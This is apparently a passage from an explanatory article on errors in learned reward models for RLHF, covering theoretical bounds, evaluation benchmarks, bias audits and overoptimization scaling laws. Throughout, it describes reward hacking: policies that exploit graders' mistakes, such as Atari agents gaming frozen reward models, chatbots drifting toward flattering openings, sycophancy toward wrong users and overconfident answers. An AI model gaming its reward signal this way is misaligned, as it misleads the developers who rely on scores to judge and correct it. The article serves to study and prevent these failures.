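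Adding cat emojis to the data may only shift the problem to another policy. A corollary in the paper shows that every possible data distribution is unsafe if at least $1/\epsilon$ policies have regret of at least $L$ and no two of them ever visit the same state-action pair. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, 100 such policies are enough. Their shares of the data cannot add up to more than 100%, so however the developer chooses the data, at least one policy has a share of 1% or less. The reward model can give false rewards there and still keep its average error within 0.01.

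The corollary applies to the chatbot if each bad policy always answers harmfully in its own style. Fluri and colleagues argue that such conditions are not uncommon, and a count of possible styles supports them. Ten independent yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer is formal, give 1,024 styles, enough to make every distribution unsafe even at $\epsilon = 0.001$. Avoiding this requires lowering $\epsilon$ further, to the impractical limits of the positive theorem.

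For policies trained without a penalty, the paper also shows that the safe data distributions are exactly those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. In the chatbot example, suppose there is one dangerous request, with one refusal worth 1 and several harmful answers worth 0. A reward model can mislead the policy by scoring a harmful answer as high as the refusal, or the refusal as low as a harmful answer. The average error from either change equals the altered response's share of the data. The distribution is therefore safe exactly when every response has a share above $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is easy with ten responses and impossible with 100. In realistic tasks, the inequalities depend on the intended reward and on how the environment behaves, so nobody can write them down or use them to decide what data to collect.

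### What a penalty for leaving the starting model changes

These results assume that the policy maximizes its score without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the paper repeats the analysis with such a penalty. A weaker form of the positive result still holds. If training on the intended reward with the same penalty would change the starting model at all, and the data cover every pair, then a small enough error guarantees a policy with less regret than the starting model, though the improvement may be small.

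The negative result also holds with the penalty. The data distribution is unsafe if some deterministic policy that makes the worst possible choice everywhere has a share of the data of at most $\epsilon/(1+C)$, where $C$ is a finite number that depends on the task, the penalty and $L$. The false reward must now be larger to outweigh the penalty, so the behaviour must be rarer to keep the average error low.

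Fluri and colleagues prove a separate theorem for RLHF on language models, where the reward model learns from comparisons of the starting model's own responses and the policy is trained with a KL penalty. They show that if every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give, the data are unsafe whichever prompts the developers choose. They expect real systems to meet this condition because language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

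An unlikely response can be dangerous even though the penalty exists to suppress unlikely responses, because the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the KL-optimal policy grows very quickly with the score. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the bad response has an intended reward of 0, and every other response has an intended reward of 1 and is scored correctly. The table shows the false score that would make the bad response half of the policy's output.

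| Starting probability of the bad response | False score needed | Contribution to average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.0017 |
| 1 in a million | 2.4 | 0.0000024 |
| 1 in a trillion | 3.8 | 0.0000000000038 |

Making the response a million times rarer raises the score it needs by only 1.4 points but cuts its effect on the average error almost a millionfold. So in the worst case, a rarer harmful error is much harder to detect but only slightly harder to exploit.

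This conclusion applies less to individual strings of text, which are far rarer than anything in the table. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used an automated search to find text that the open reward model Starling 7B would score as highly as possible. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the language model's normal output, but the natural logarithm of its probability was about −1,340. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would need an advantage of about 134 points to take over the policy's output, and its actual advantage was less than 2. The penalty is a strong defence against isolated strings like this one. It is weaker against a style, which includes so many strings that its total probability may be one in a million or much higher.

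Developers can also cap the scores. The paper's definition of safety allows the reward model to output any number, and the false scores in the table all lie above the highest intended reward. With a cap at 1, the bad response could only tie with the good ones, and the KL-optimal policy would give it no more often than before. The cap helps less on a difficult prompt where good responses score only 0.3. A bad style that scores 1 there beats them by 0.7, which multiplies its odds relative to theirs by about 1,100. If the starting model used that style once in 1,000 responses, the trained model would use it in about half.

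The form of the penalty also affects how much the optimal policy can raise a response's probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares penalties when rewards have a limited range. With a range of 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL penalty allows an increase by a factor of up to roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000. Adding a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio of the new probability to the old one rather than its logarithm, lowers that factor to about 11.

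### How likely is the worst case?

Fluri and colleagues treat reward learning and policy training as black boxes. They ask whether a misleading reward model could exist within the error limit, but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one. Lukas Fluri cautions that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and that it is still unclear to what extent these failures explain the errors seen in practice. He calls the results weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use.

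A network might avoid the cat-emoji error because it has learned to recognise harmful content in other styles. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the evidence from practice is only moderately reassuring. *reWordBench* (2025) found that the top reward models on a standard benchmark were all brittle to small changes in the text that preserved its meaning or the correct ranking. This suggests that errors of style are common, but not that they are large enough, or in the right places, to make a harmful answer score highest.

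Kwa and colleagues replace the worst case with an assumption about how errors are distributed. They prove that if errors are unrelated to true quality and very large errors are exponentially rare, loosening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper limit. If very large errors are more common than that, some policies can reach any reward-model score while staying close to the starting model and being no better than it. In the scores from the two open reward models they examined, extreme values mostly looked exponentially rare. However, they think real errors probably do depend on true quality, in which case the first result would not apply.

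Errors that no adversary chose can also survive, because nobody samples the responses where they occur. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a grader that overrates a class of rare bad outputs. Experts label samples from the starting model, and each label corrects only the labeled output's score. Suppose bad outputs make up 1% of what the starting model produces, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds. The grader scores them 1 when they deserve −1, and correctly scores good outputs 0. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, their theorem implies that even after 180,000 labels, bad outputs make up at least 73% of the trained policy's responses with probability at least 95%. About 20,000 labels would be enough if the samples came from a distribution designed to reach the rare kinds.

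The assumption that a label corrects only one output is pessimistic, since a network would also apply the correction to similar outputs. But the paper's experiments support the same conclusion. They used language-model judges, not reward models trained on preferences, in a clinical note-writing task and a controlled test of flattery. Correcting the judge on ordinary samples left the reward hacking in place, while correcting it on the specially chosen samples reduced the hacking.

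The assumption of an optimal policy is also questionable, because real training takes a limited number of steps and learns mostly from responses the policy already gives. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that reward errors on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect training over a limited time. Their proof covers a simple setting with one prompt, exact gradients, no KL penalty and a policy that is linear in fixed features. They measure training time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If feature lengths and reward errors are at most 1, and the wrongly scored responses start with a total probability below about 9 in 10 million, the errors change the policy's probabilities by at most one percentage point after one unit of training time. For the same guarantee after two units, the starting probability must be below about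 4 in 100 billion.

This result is consistent with the RLHF theorem of Fluri and colleagues. A policy optimal for the reward model would give the overrated response however rare it was, whereas a training run of fixed length may never reach it. The errors most likely to do damage are therefore on behaviour rare enough to be absent from the test set but common enough to come up in training.

That middle range can be wide, because the reward model's data can differ from the policy's output. If the comparisons contain few prompts in Welsh but the policy is trained on many, its ordinary Welsh answers will be common in training but rare in the reward model's data. The result of Shang and colleagues does not cover these answers, because it concerns responses that the starting policy seldom gives.

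Even with a safe distribution, the trained policy could still be unsafe, because these theorems, like most of the earlier bounds, assume perfect policy training. In the one-step form of the one-in-a-million case, with a single prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the reward model's errors can add at most 0.07 to regret. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the highest available score could then have a regret of 0.12, above the limit of 0.1 that the theorem seemed to guarantee.

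The same omission matters for the paper's suggestion that error-regret mismatch may explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give answers it should refuse. A jailbreak could work because the reward model overrates some style of harmful answer, or because the policy fails to refuse an unusual request even though the reward model would have scored its answer poorly. Developers can begin to tell which by scoring the harmful answer and a refusal with the reward model. If the harmful answer scores higher, the reward model is wrong, at least on that prompt. If the refusal scores higher, the policy gave the answer that the reward model rates lower, and a better reward model alone may not fix the problem.

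## Checking a reward model for errors before training on it

Developers need a jailbreak that already works to compare a refusal with a jailbroken answer. Before policy training, they have only the reward model and whatever responses they can collect, so they have to search more broadly for the reward model's errors. The checks range from measuring accuracy on a public benchmark, which is the quickest and takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, to the slowest, which requires training a whole policy.

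### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Evaluators usually start by testing the reward model on comparisons held out of its training data. They measure how often it gives the higher score to the response that the judge chose. Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy near 50% rules a reward model out. A high accuracy is harder to interpret because it covers only prompts and responses like those in the test, and even there a tiny average error can hide a disastrous individual error.

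The choice of test responses can reverse the ranking of two reward models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training comparisons used the starting policy's own responses. The model trained only on such comparisons correctly ranked 66% of pairs from the starting policy and 63% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' responses. The model trained on no such comparisons correctly ranked 59% and 76%. An evaluator who tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the reward model that was least accurate on the starting policy's responses. In these experiments, reward models like that one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

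Public benchmarks cover a wider range of prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts that test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions, staying on topic and handling questions with several equally good answers. In most of these domains, the reward model has to give its highest score to the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them.

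The best reward model in the original results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 on average but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". It still led the leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* appeared in 2026. The precise-instruction domain has 160 prompts, so sampling error alone is about 7 points either way at 95% confidence, and a small difference between two reward models there is weak evidence that one is better.

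### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

A benchmark is useful if its scores predict what happens when developers use the reward model. Malik and colleagues first tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without further training. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

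The prediction was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a standard algorithm. They averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tasks, and the starting policy's average was 54.1. Four of the reward models illustrate the pattern. The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

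| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, highest-scoring | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu, trained too aggressively | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy. But among the Tulu-based reward models that scored about 50 or higher and whose training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO, policy quality varied only from 59.5 to 60.7. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only on a dataset with other prompts scored about 66 on the benchmark, but their policies reached only 57.0 and 58.5. The Llama-based reward model in the table was the best of the 17 at choosing responses, yet it barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct were built from the same pretrained network and differ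 only in their later training, so even a modest mismatch between the reward model and the policy can affect the result more than a 20-point difference in benchmark score.

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by task results. They therefore measure how much a reward model can help up to that point, but not how badly the policy would have deteriorated with more training. Two reward models that tie at 60 could differ greatly in how soon overoptimization begins.

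Other studies also find that accuracy is a weak predictor. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. None of their accuracy measures correlated above 0.4 with the policy's true improvement, and some correlations were negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. Its developers made this comparison themselves, and RewardBench 2 shows how much such a correlation can depend on which policies and reward models are sampled.

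### Correct rankings with too little spread

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on the distances between them. In the simplest form of training, the policy stores one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each response, and a higher logit makes that response more probable. Each logit changes in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. If all the responses that the policy is likely to give score close to the average, nothing moves much.

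Suppose a policy gives four responses equally often, and two reward models score them as follows.

| Response | Intended reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

Model A ranks all six pairs correctly. Model B swaps the middle two responses, so its accuracy is 83%. But the variance of the scores is 0.0005 for A and 0.13 for B, and at the start of training the policy's intended reward rises 15 times as fast under B. The policy gap under A is misleading because it is only 0.03, which makes training look nearly finished, while the policy's regret is 0.5.

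Multiplying A's scores by a constant would solve the problem in this example, but it would not help a reward model whose scores differ mainly among responses the policy never gives. Such a model might score gibberish 0, an expert's essay 1, and everything the policy writes close to 0.5. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. This limit applies to the intended reward as well as to the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is.

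They checked this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, again using a reward model as the gold standard. By compressing the gold scores without changing their order, they made a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. Because of its low variance, it raised the gold score much more slowly than learned reward models with variances between 0.31 and 0.63 on the same scale. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one learned reward model worked better than training on the gold scores. With longer training, the gold score under learned reward models levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy exploited their errors (reward hacking).

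Across the six reward models in this experiment, the gold score's rise after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two measures. The negative correlation should not be taken as a general rule, because there were only six models and one was built to be accurate but ineffective. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models.

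Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but nearly identical scores to another's. When the same researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. Checking variance takes little compute: developers sample several responses to each prompt from the policy they intend to train, put the reward models' scores on a common scale and compare their spread.

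The same update rule explains why some ranking errors do no harm. Suppose the best response is worth 1 but has a probability of only 1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 30%, and the rest are worth −1. With correct scores, the mediocre response's logit initially grows about 26 times as fast as the best one's, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, only the best response's logit grows. Shang and colleagues prove that in such cases correct scores can delay learning the best response for an arbitrarily long time. They found a similar effect when a program graded whether a policy satisfied two required formatting rules. Giving half credit for each rule could lead the policy to learn only the easier one.

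They therefore propose an accuracy measure that does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's current average, because training will usually make those responses rarer. This measure generally predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with improvement were still among the weak ones reported above.

### Searching for systematic bias

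An average over thousands of comparisons can hide a consistent preference for some irrelevant feature, which a policy could learn to exploit. An evaluator can look for such a preference by changing one feature of a response without changing its correctness, then checking whether the score changes. *One Bias After Another* applies this method to four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small network.

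To test the effect of length, the researchers took school mathematics problems and generated a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a long-winded correct answer (477 words) for each. They measured how often each correct answer outscored the wrong one. To test the effect of confidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers and measured how much less often they then outscored a plainly stated wrong answer.

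To test for sycophancy, they kept only questions for which the reward model scored the right option highest. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt and counted how often the reward model favoured the answer that agreed with the user. To test the effect of answer order, they listed the options in a sentence and compared the reward model's accuracy when the right option came first and when it came last.

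| Reward model | Correct answer wins, normal → long | Loss from hedging (points) | Agrees with wrong user | Effect of answer order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 24.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 4.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 18.2 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 37.2 |

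The order effects were measured on mathematics questions, but they vary greatly by subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the effect was 24.3 points on mathematics and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. An audit on one subject may therefore miss a bias that is large on another.

The length results show that correcting one bias can introduce another. DeBERTa is biased towards long answers, and the developers of the newer models curated their training data to remove this bias. Those models now penalize length so strongly that they more often score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. A policy trained on them might learn to leave out explanations that a user needs.

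Given two wrong answers, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged one higher in at most 10% of cases on each of four datasets. This suggests that training on it could make a policy overconfident, because the policy would score better by stating its mistakes with confidence.

To audit style as well, the researchers measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models, compared with the other models, and correlated this with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular pairs of reward model and language model. For those pairs, familiarity of style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in reward rankings, by the paper's rough measure.

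The researchers did not train policies on the reward models, so their results don't show how much a policy would learn from these biases. When they used the reward models to choose among 64 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, correcting the length bias raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. A bias that looks large in a controlled pair may therefore matter little among the responses a model actually gives. However, training a policy for thousands of steps could move it much further towards the biased feature than selecting from 64 samples can.

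### Biases inherited from the base model

An audit of this kind finds only the biases that someone thought to test. Christian and colleagues used a more open-ended search, scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a one-word answer. They ran it on ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and sorted the answers with psychologists' word lists. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five relationship words and no achievement words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for Llama-based models.

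The differences were already present in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words, both before and after instruction training. To see whether preference data would remove them, the researchers trained new reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during about the first third of training. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close the gap between either model and a reward model based on Qwen, another model family.

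These results do not measure error directly, because nobody can say which one-word answer is correct. But both reward models learned from the same judgements, so the difference between them can't have come from the judges. When the data don't determine how a reward model should score an answer, the base model influences the score.

When a policy and its reward model share a base model and a leaning, that leaning affects the trained policy through both its starting probabilities and the reward. Suppose the policy starts out twice as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reward model scores "freedom" 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, fully optimizing the policy against the penalized reward multiplies the odds of "freedom" over "love" by $e$, from 2 to about 5.4. If the reward model leaned equally far toward "love", the odds would fall to about 0.7.

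The same overlap would make mistakes harder to correct and detect. Suppose the starting policy and the reward model are each wrong on 20% of two-way choices. If their errors are independent, the reward model is right on 80% of the policy's mistakes, and the two disagree on 32% of choices, which an evaluator can then check for errors. If their errors coincide exactly, the reward model corrects none of the policy's mistakes and the two never disagree. Real systems presumably fall in between. Christian and colleagues measured the leanings of reward models and language models but not of policies trained from them, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

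Using 977 prompts and responses from eight language models, Malik and colleagues showed that reward models rank the output of their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. But in their PPO experiments, training worked better when the reward model and policy were closely matched. One option is to train on a closely matched reward model and check it for disagreements with another built on an unrelated base. If both were trained on the same preference data, however, they could still share the judges' mistakes.

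### Looking at how the score is computed

A reward model may give the right scores for the wrong reason. In the maze example, a reward model that rewards red objects scores every maze correctly as long as all the doors are red, so no test on those mazes can reveal the error. An evaluator who can see that the score depends on colour knows in advance that the model will score mazes with blue doors incorrectly.

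Michaud, Gleave and Russell tried to check learned reward models for errors in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), using methods that show which parts of an input most affect a network's output. They found that the models often relied on accidental features of the training environment. Such a model can train a good policy where the feature accompanies success, but fail where it does not. The methods were imperfect because they often highlighted changes in the reward that made no difference to what a policy should do.

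*One Bias After Another* tests a suspected rule by removing it. The researchers averaged the reward model's internal activations over long-winded correct answers, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the activation for some response, they replaced $h$ with

$$h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

which deletes the component along $p$, and then computed the score as usual. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rate at which long correct answers beat wrong ones rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while the rate for concise ones hardly changed. This is good evidence that the direction caused much of the penalty for length. The same treatment reduced the bias against hedging in all five models and the order effects in some.

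Removing the direction for agreement with the user failed as a fix for sycophancy because it also made the reward models less likely to favor agreement when the user was right.

Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers report this as proof that the correction does little damage. It also means that a reward model can get nearly the same benchmark score whether it has a large length bias or almost none.

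Reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict can be inspected more directly. *R-Align* (2026) compares the usual accuracy of such models with a score that also requires the stated reasons to be sound. Accuracy alone predicted the results of RLHF weakly, while the stricter score had a correlation of 0.947 with them on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. The written reasons may still differ from whatever produced the verdict, so sound reasons are weaker evidence than a successful intervention on the network.

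### Training a fresh policy on the frozen reward model

Some developers update the reward model while the policy is learning, as Christiano and colleagues did. A good policy at the end of that process does not show that the final reward model is good. Earlier work had mostly judged reward models learned from preferences by the policies trained alongside them, but McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), froze such reward models and used them to train new policies from scratch. Some of the reward models could not train new policies successfully, in both small tabular tasks and simulated control tasks. How badly the new policies failed depended on the design of the reward model and on which behaviour its training data contained.

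Training a reward model and a policy together can hide the reward model's errors. In a hypothetical case, early comparisons teach a walking robot's reward model that walking is better than lying still. Once the policy always walks, new comparisons concern only how smoothly it walks, and after enough updates the reward model may score anything smooth highly, even lying still. The original policy keeps walking because it never tries lying down again. But a new policy trained on the same reward model starts on the floor, gets a high score there and never gets up.

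Language model training usually freezes the reward model already, so the equivalent test is to train the policy again from a different starting model or on different prompts. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, which are a test of this kind, the Llama-based reward models did badly despite their high accuracy.

If the new policy scores highly but behaves badly, the error is in the reward model. If the policy's score has hardly risen, its early responses may have received scores too close together for it to learn from. A success shows only that the reward model can train this policy in these situations.

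### Reading a mixed set of results

Reward models rarely pass or fail every check. Skywork-Llama-8B scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.4 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Yet in the bias audit, the Qwen-based model was better at telling right from wrong mathematics answers at both answer lengths, and it agreed with mistaken users less often. Those results are more relevant than the RewardBench 2 average for a tutoring system, whose users often state wrong answers. If the system's policy is based on Llama, the Qwen-based model might still train it poorly, and only a trial run can show whether it does.

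A reward model's bias matters more when the policy has more opportunity to exploit it. A chatbot can easily learn to sound more confident, so a penalty for hedging deserves attention even if the reward model is very accurate. A bias related to the order of answer options matters much less if users seldom supply options.

When a reward model's accuracy is high but a trial policy improves little, the first thing to examine is the spread of scores on that policy's own responses. When accuracy is mediocre but the trial policy does well, as with the reward model that scored 49.8, developers can continue the run past its best checkpoint to see how quickly quality falls. If an internal test shows that the score depends on an accidental feature, good results from a trial policy are not reassuring until someone has tested the policy in cases where that feature and the intended goal favor different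 responses.

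## Limiting how far the policy exploits reward-model errors

Checks before policy training miss some of a reward model's errors, and training then tends to exploit them. This can happen even if the policy has no representation of the reward model or its errors. The training algorithm makes a response more frequent whenever it scores above the policy's average, whether that score is accurate or too high.

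Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses open with praise for the user, and the reward model scores these 1 point above all others for no good reason. In the simplest form of training, with one stored logit for praise and one for everything else, the share of praise rises from 1% to 2% in about 26 units of training time (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps). It reaches 4% after another 13 units and 8% after another 7. Growth speeds up because the algorithm can reinforce only what the policy already does, and each increase gives it more praise to reinforce. Ordinary trial and error is enough for a policy to exploit its grader's mistakes, though a policy that deliberately looked for them might exploit them sooner.

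### A frozen reward model in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies to play nine video games without access to the score. The reward came from a model trained on human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs a program made the comparisons from the true game score, so they contained no human misjudgements. The researchers also blacked out the score on the screen so that the networks could not read it.

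Normally the reward model kept receiving new comparisons while the policy trained. To test its quality, the researchers took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. A finished reward model should have made learning easier, but in no game did the new policy do significantly better than the original ones, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. Leike and colleagues present this result as an example of gaming the reward model, because the modelled score rises during training while the actual game score collapses.

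For Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on the program's comparisons matched the true score well on the behaviour of the policy it was trained with. Like the hypothetical walking robot's reward model, it failed on behaviour that that policy did not show. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model.

Human comparisons caused a different problem. The contractors seemed to prefer clips in which the policy explored in particular directions, perhaps to encourage exploration. The resulting reward models contained "reward pits" that trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The error was in the contractors' preferences, which the reward models had learned.

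A game limits this exploitation somewhat, because the policy has to find a sequence of moves that produces the overrated images. A chatbot has no such obstacle, because it writes the text that its reward model scores. Leike and colleagues were unsure whether better reward models could prevent such gaming in practice, and called this possibly the greatest weakness of their programme.

### The curve of overoptimization

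The Atari result shows that a policy can get worse as its score rises, but not how much training is too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements for language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels and optimized policies against them by reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling.

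They measured how far each policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model's gold score is set to zero, these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In each formula, $a$ sets the initial gain and $b$ sets the rate at which exploitation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They doubt that the formula for reinforcement learning holds very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

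Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/2b$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and is back to zero at 148. Reducing $b$ to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 41 and raises the peak score to 2.2, so a modest gain in robustness can allow much more training before the gold score falls. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for reward models of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

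Noise alone would not make the gold score fall. If a reward model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of every point the policy gained on the reward model. If noise made up a quarter of the variance in the reward model's score, that fraction would be 0.75. The policy would improve less than its reward-model score suggested, but more optimization would never make it worse. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores after the policy's answers have become too long.

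A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. When the researchers compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They advise caution in extrapolating because they tested only two sizes and none of their models could manipulate a reward model on purpose.

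Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method would be wrong for the other. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, overoptimize too, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them as well.

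The gold standard in these experiments was another reward model, so the curves show how far a policy can exploit the difference between two networks, but not how much the gold scores differ from what people want.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of more preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did barely better than chance. Training for four passes over the same data was no better than training for one, but using four times as much data was substantially better.

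Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for data and KL divergence together. In their mathematical model, every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant, so a larger $p$ means that comparisons made for one prompt help more with others. The starting policy chooses among relevant responses without any knowledge of their rewards. A new policy may use $M$ comparisons and move by a KL divergence of at most $K$. The expected gain in gold reward is then at most

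$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Both parts of the formula follow from the fact that the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. A KL budget of $K$ allows about as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ responses, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

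| Comparisons | Data term, $p = 1$ | Ceiling, $p = 1$ | Data term, $p = 0.001$ | Ceiling, $p = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7σ | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2σ | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 3,000,000 | 15.6 nats | 5.6σ | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |

With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, moving the policy further raises the ceiling on its gain in gold reward until the KL divergence reaches 13.3 nats (the unit when KL divergence is computed with natural logarithms). After that, the reward model's score may keep rising, but the ceiling stays at 5.2σ. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this ceiling by only about 8%.

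The ceiling is probably higher than any policy can reach. The proof that large gains are possible uses a dataset that compares every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, or 774 when $M$ is 300,000. The best of 774 responses is about 3.2σ above the mean, so for $p = 1$ the true limit in this model lies between 3.2σ and 5.2σ. The formula levels off, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues turn down, because the formula bounds what the best possible use of the data could achieve, and a policy trained to maximize a flawed reward model's score can do much worse.

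Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and learned reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 per prompt. They sampled 8,192 responses from a language model for each of 128 new prompts and used the learned reward models to choose among them. They recorded the highest average gold gain each reward model achieved at any strength of selection.

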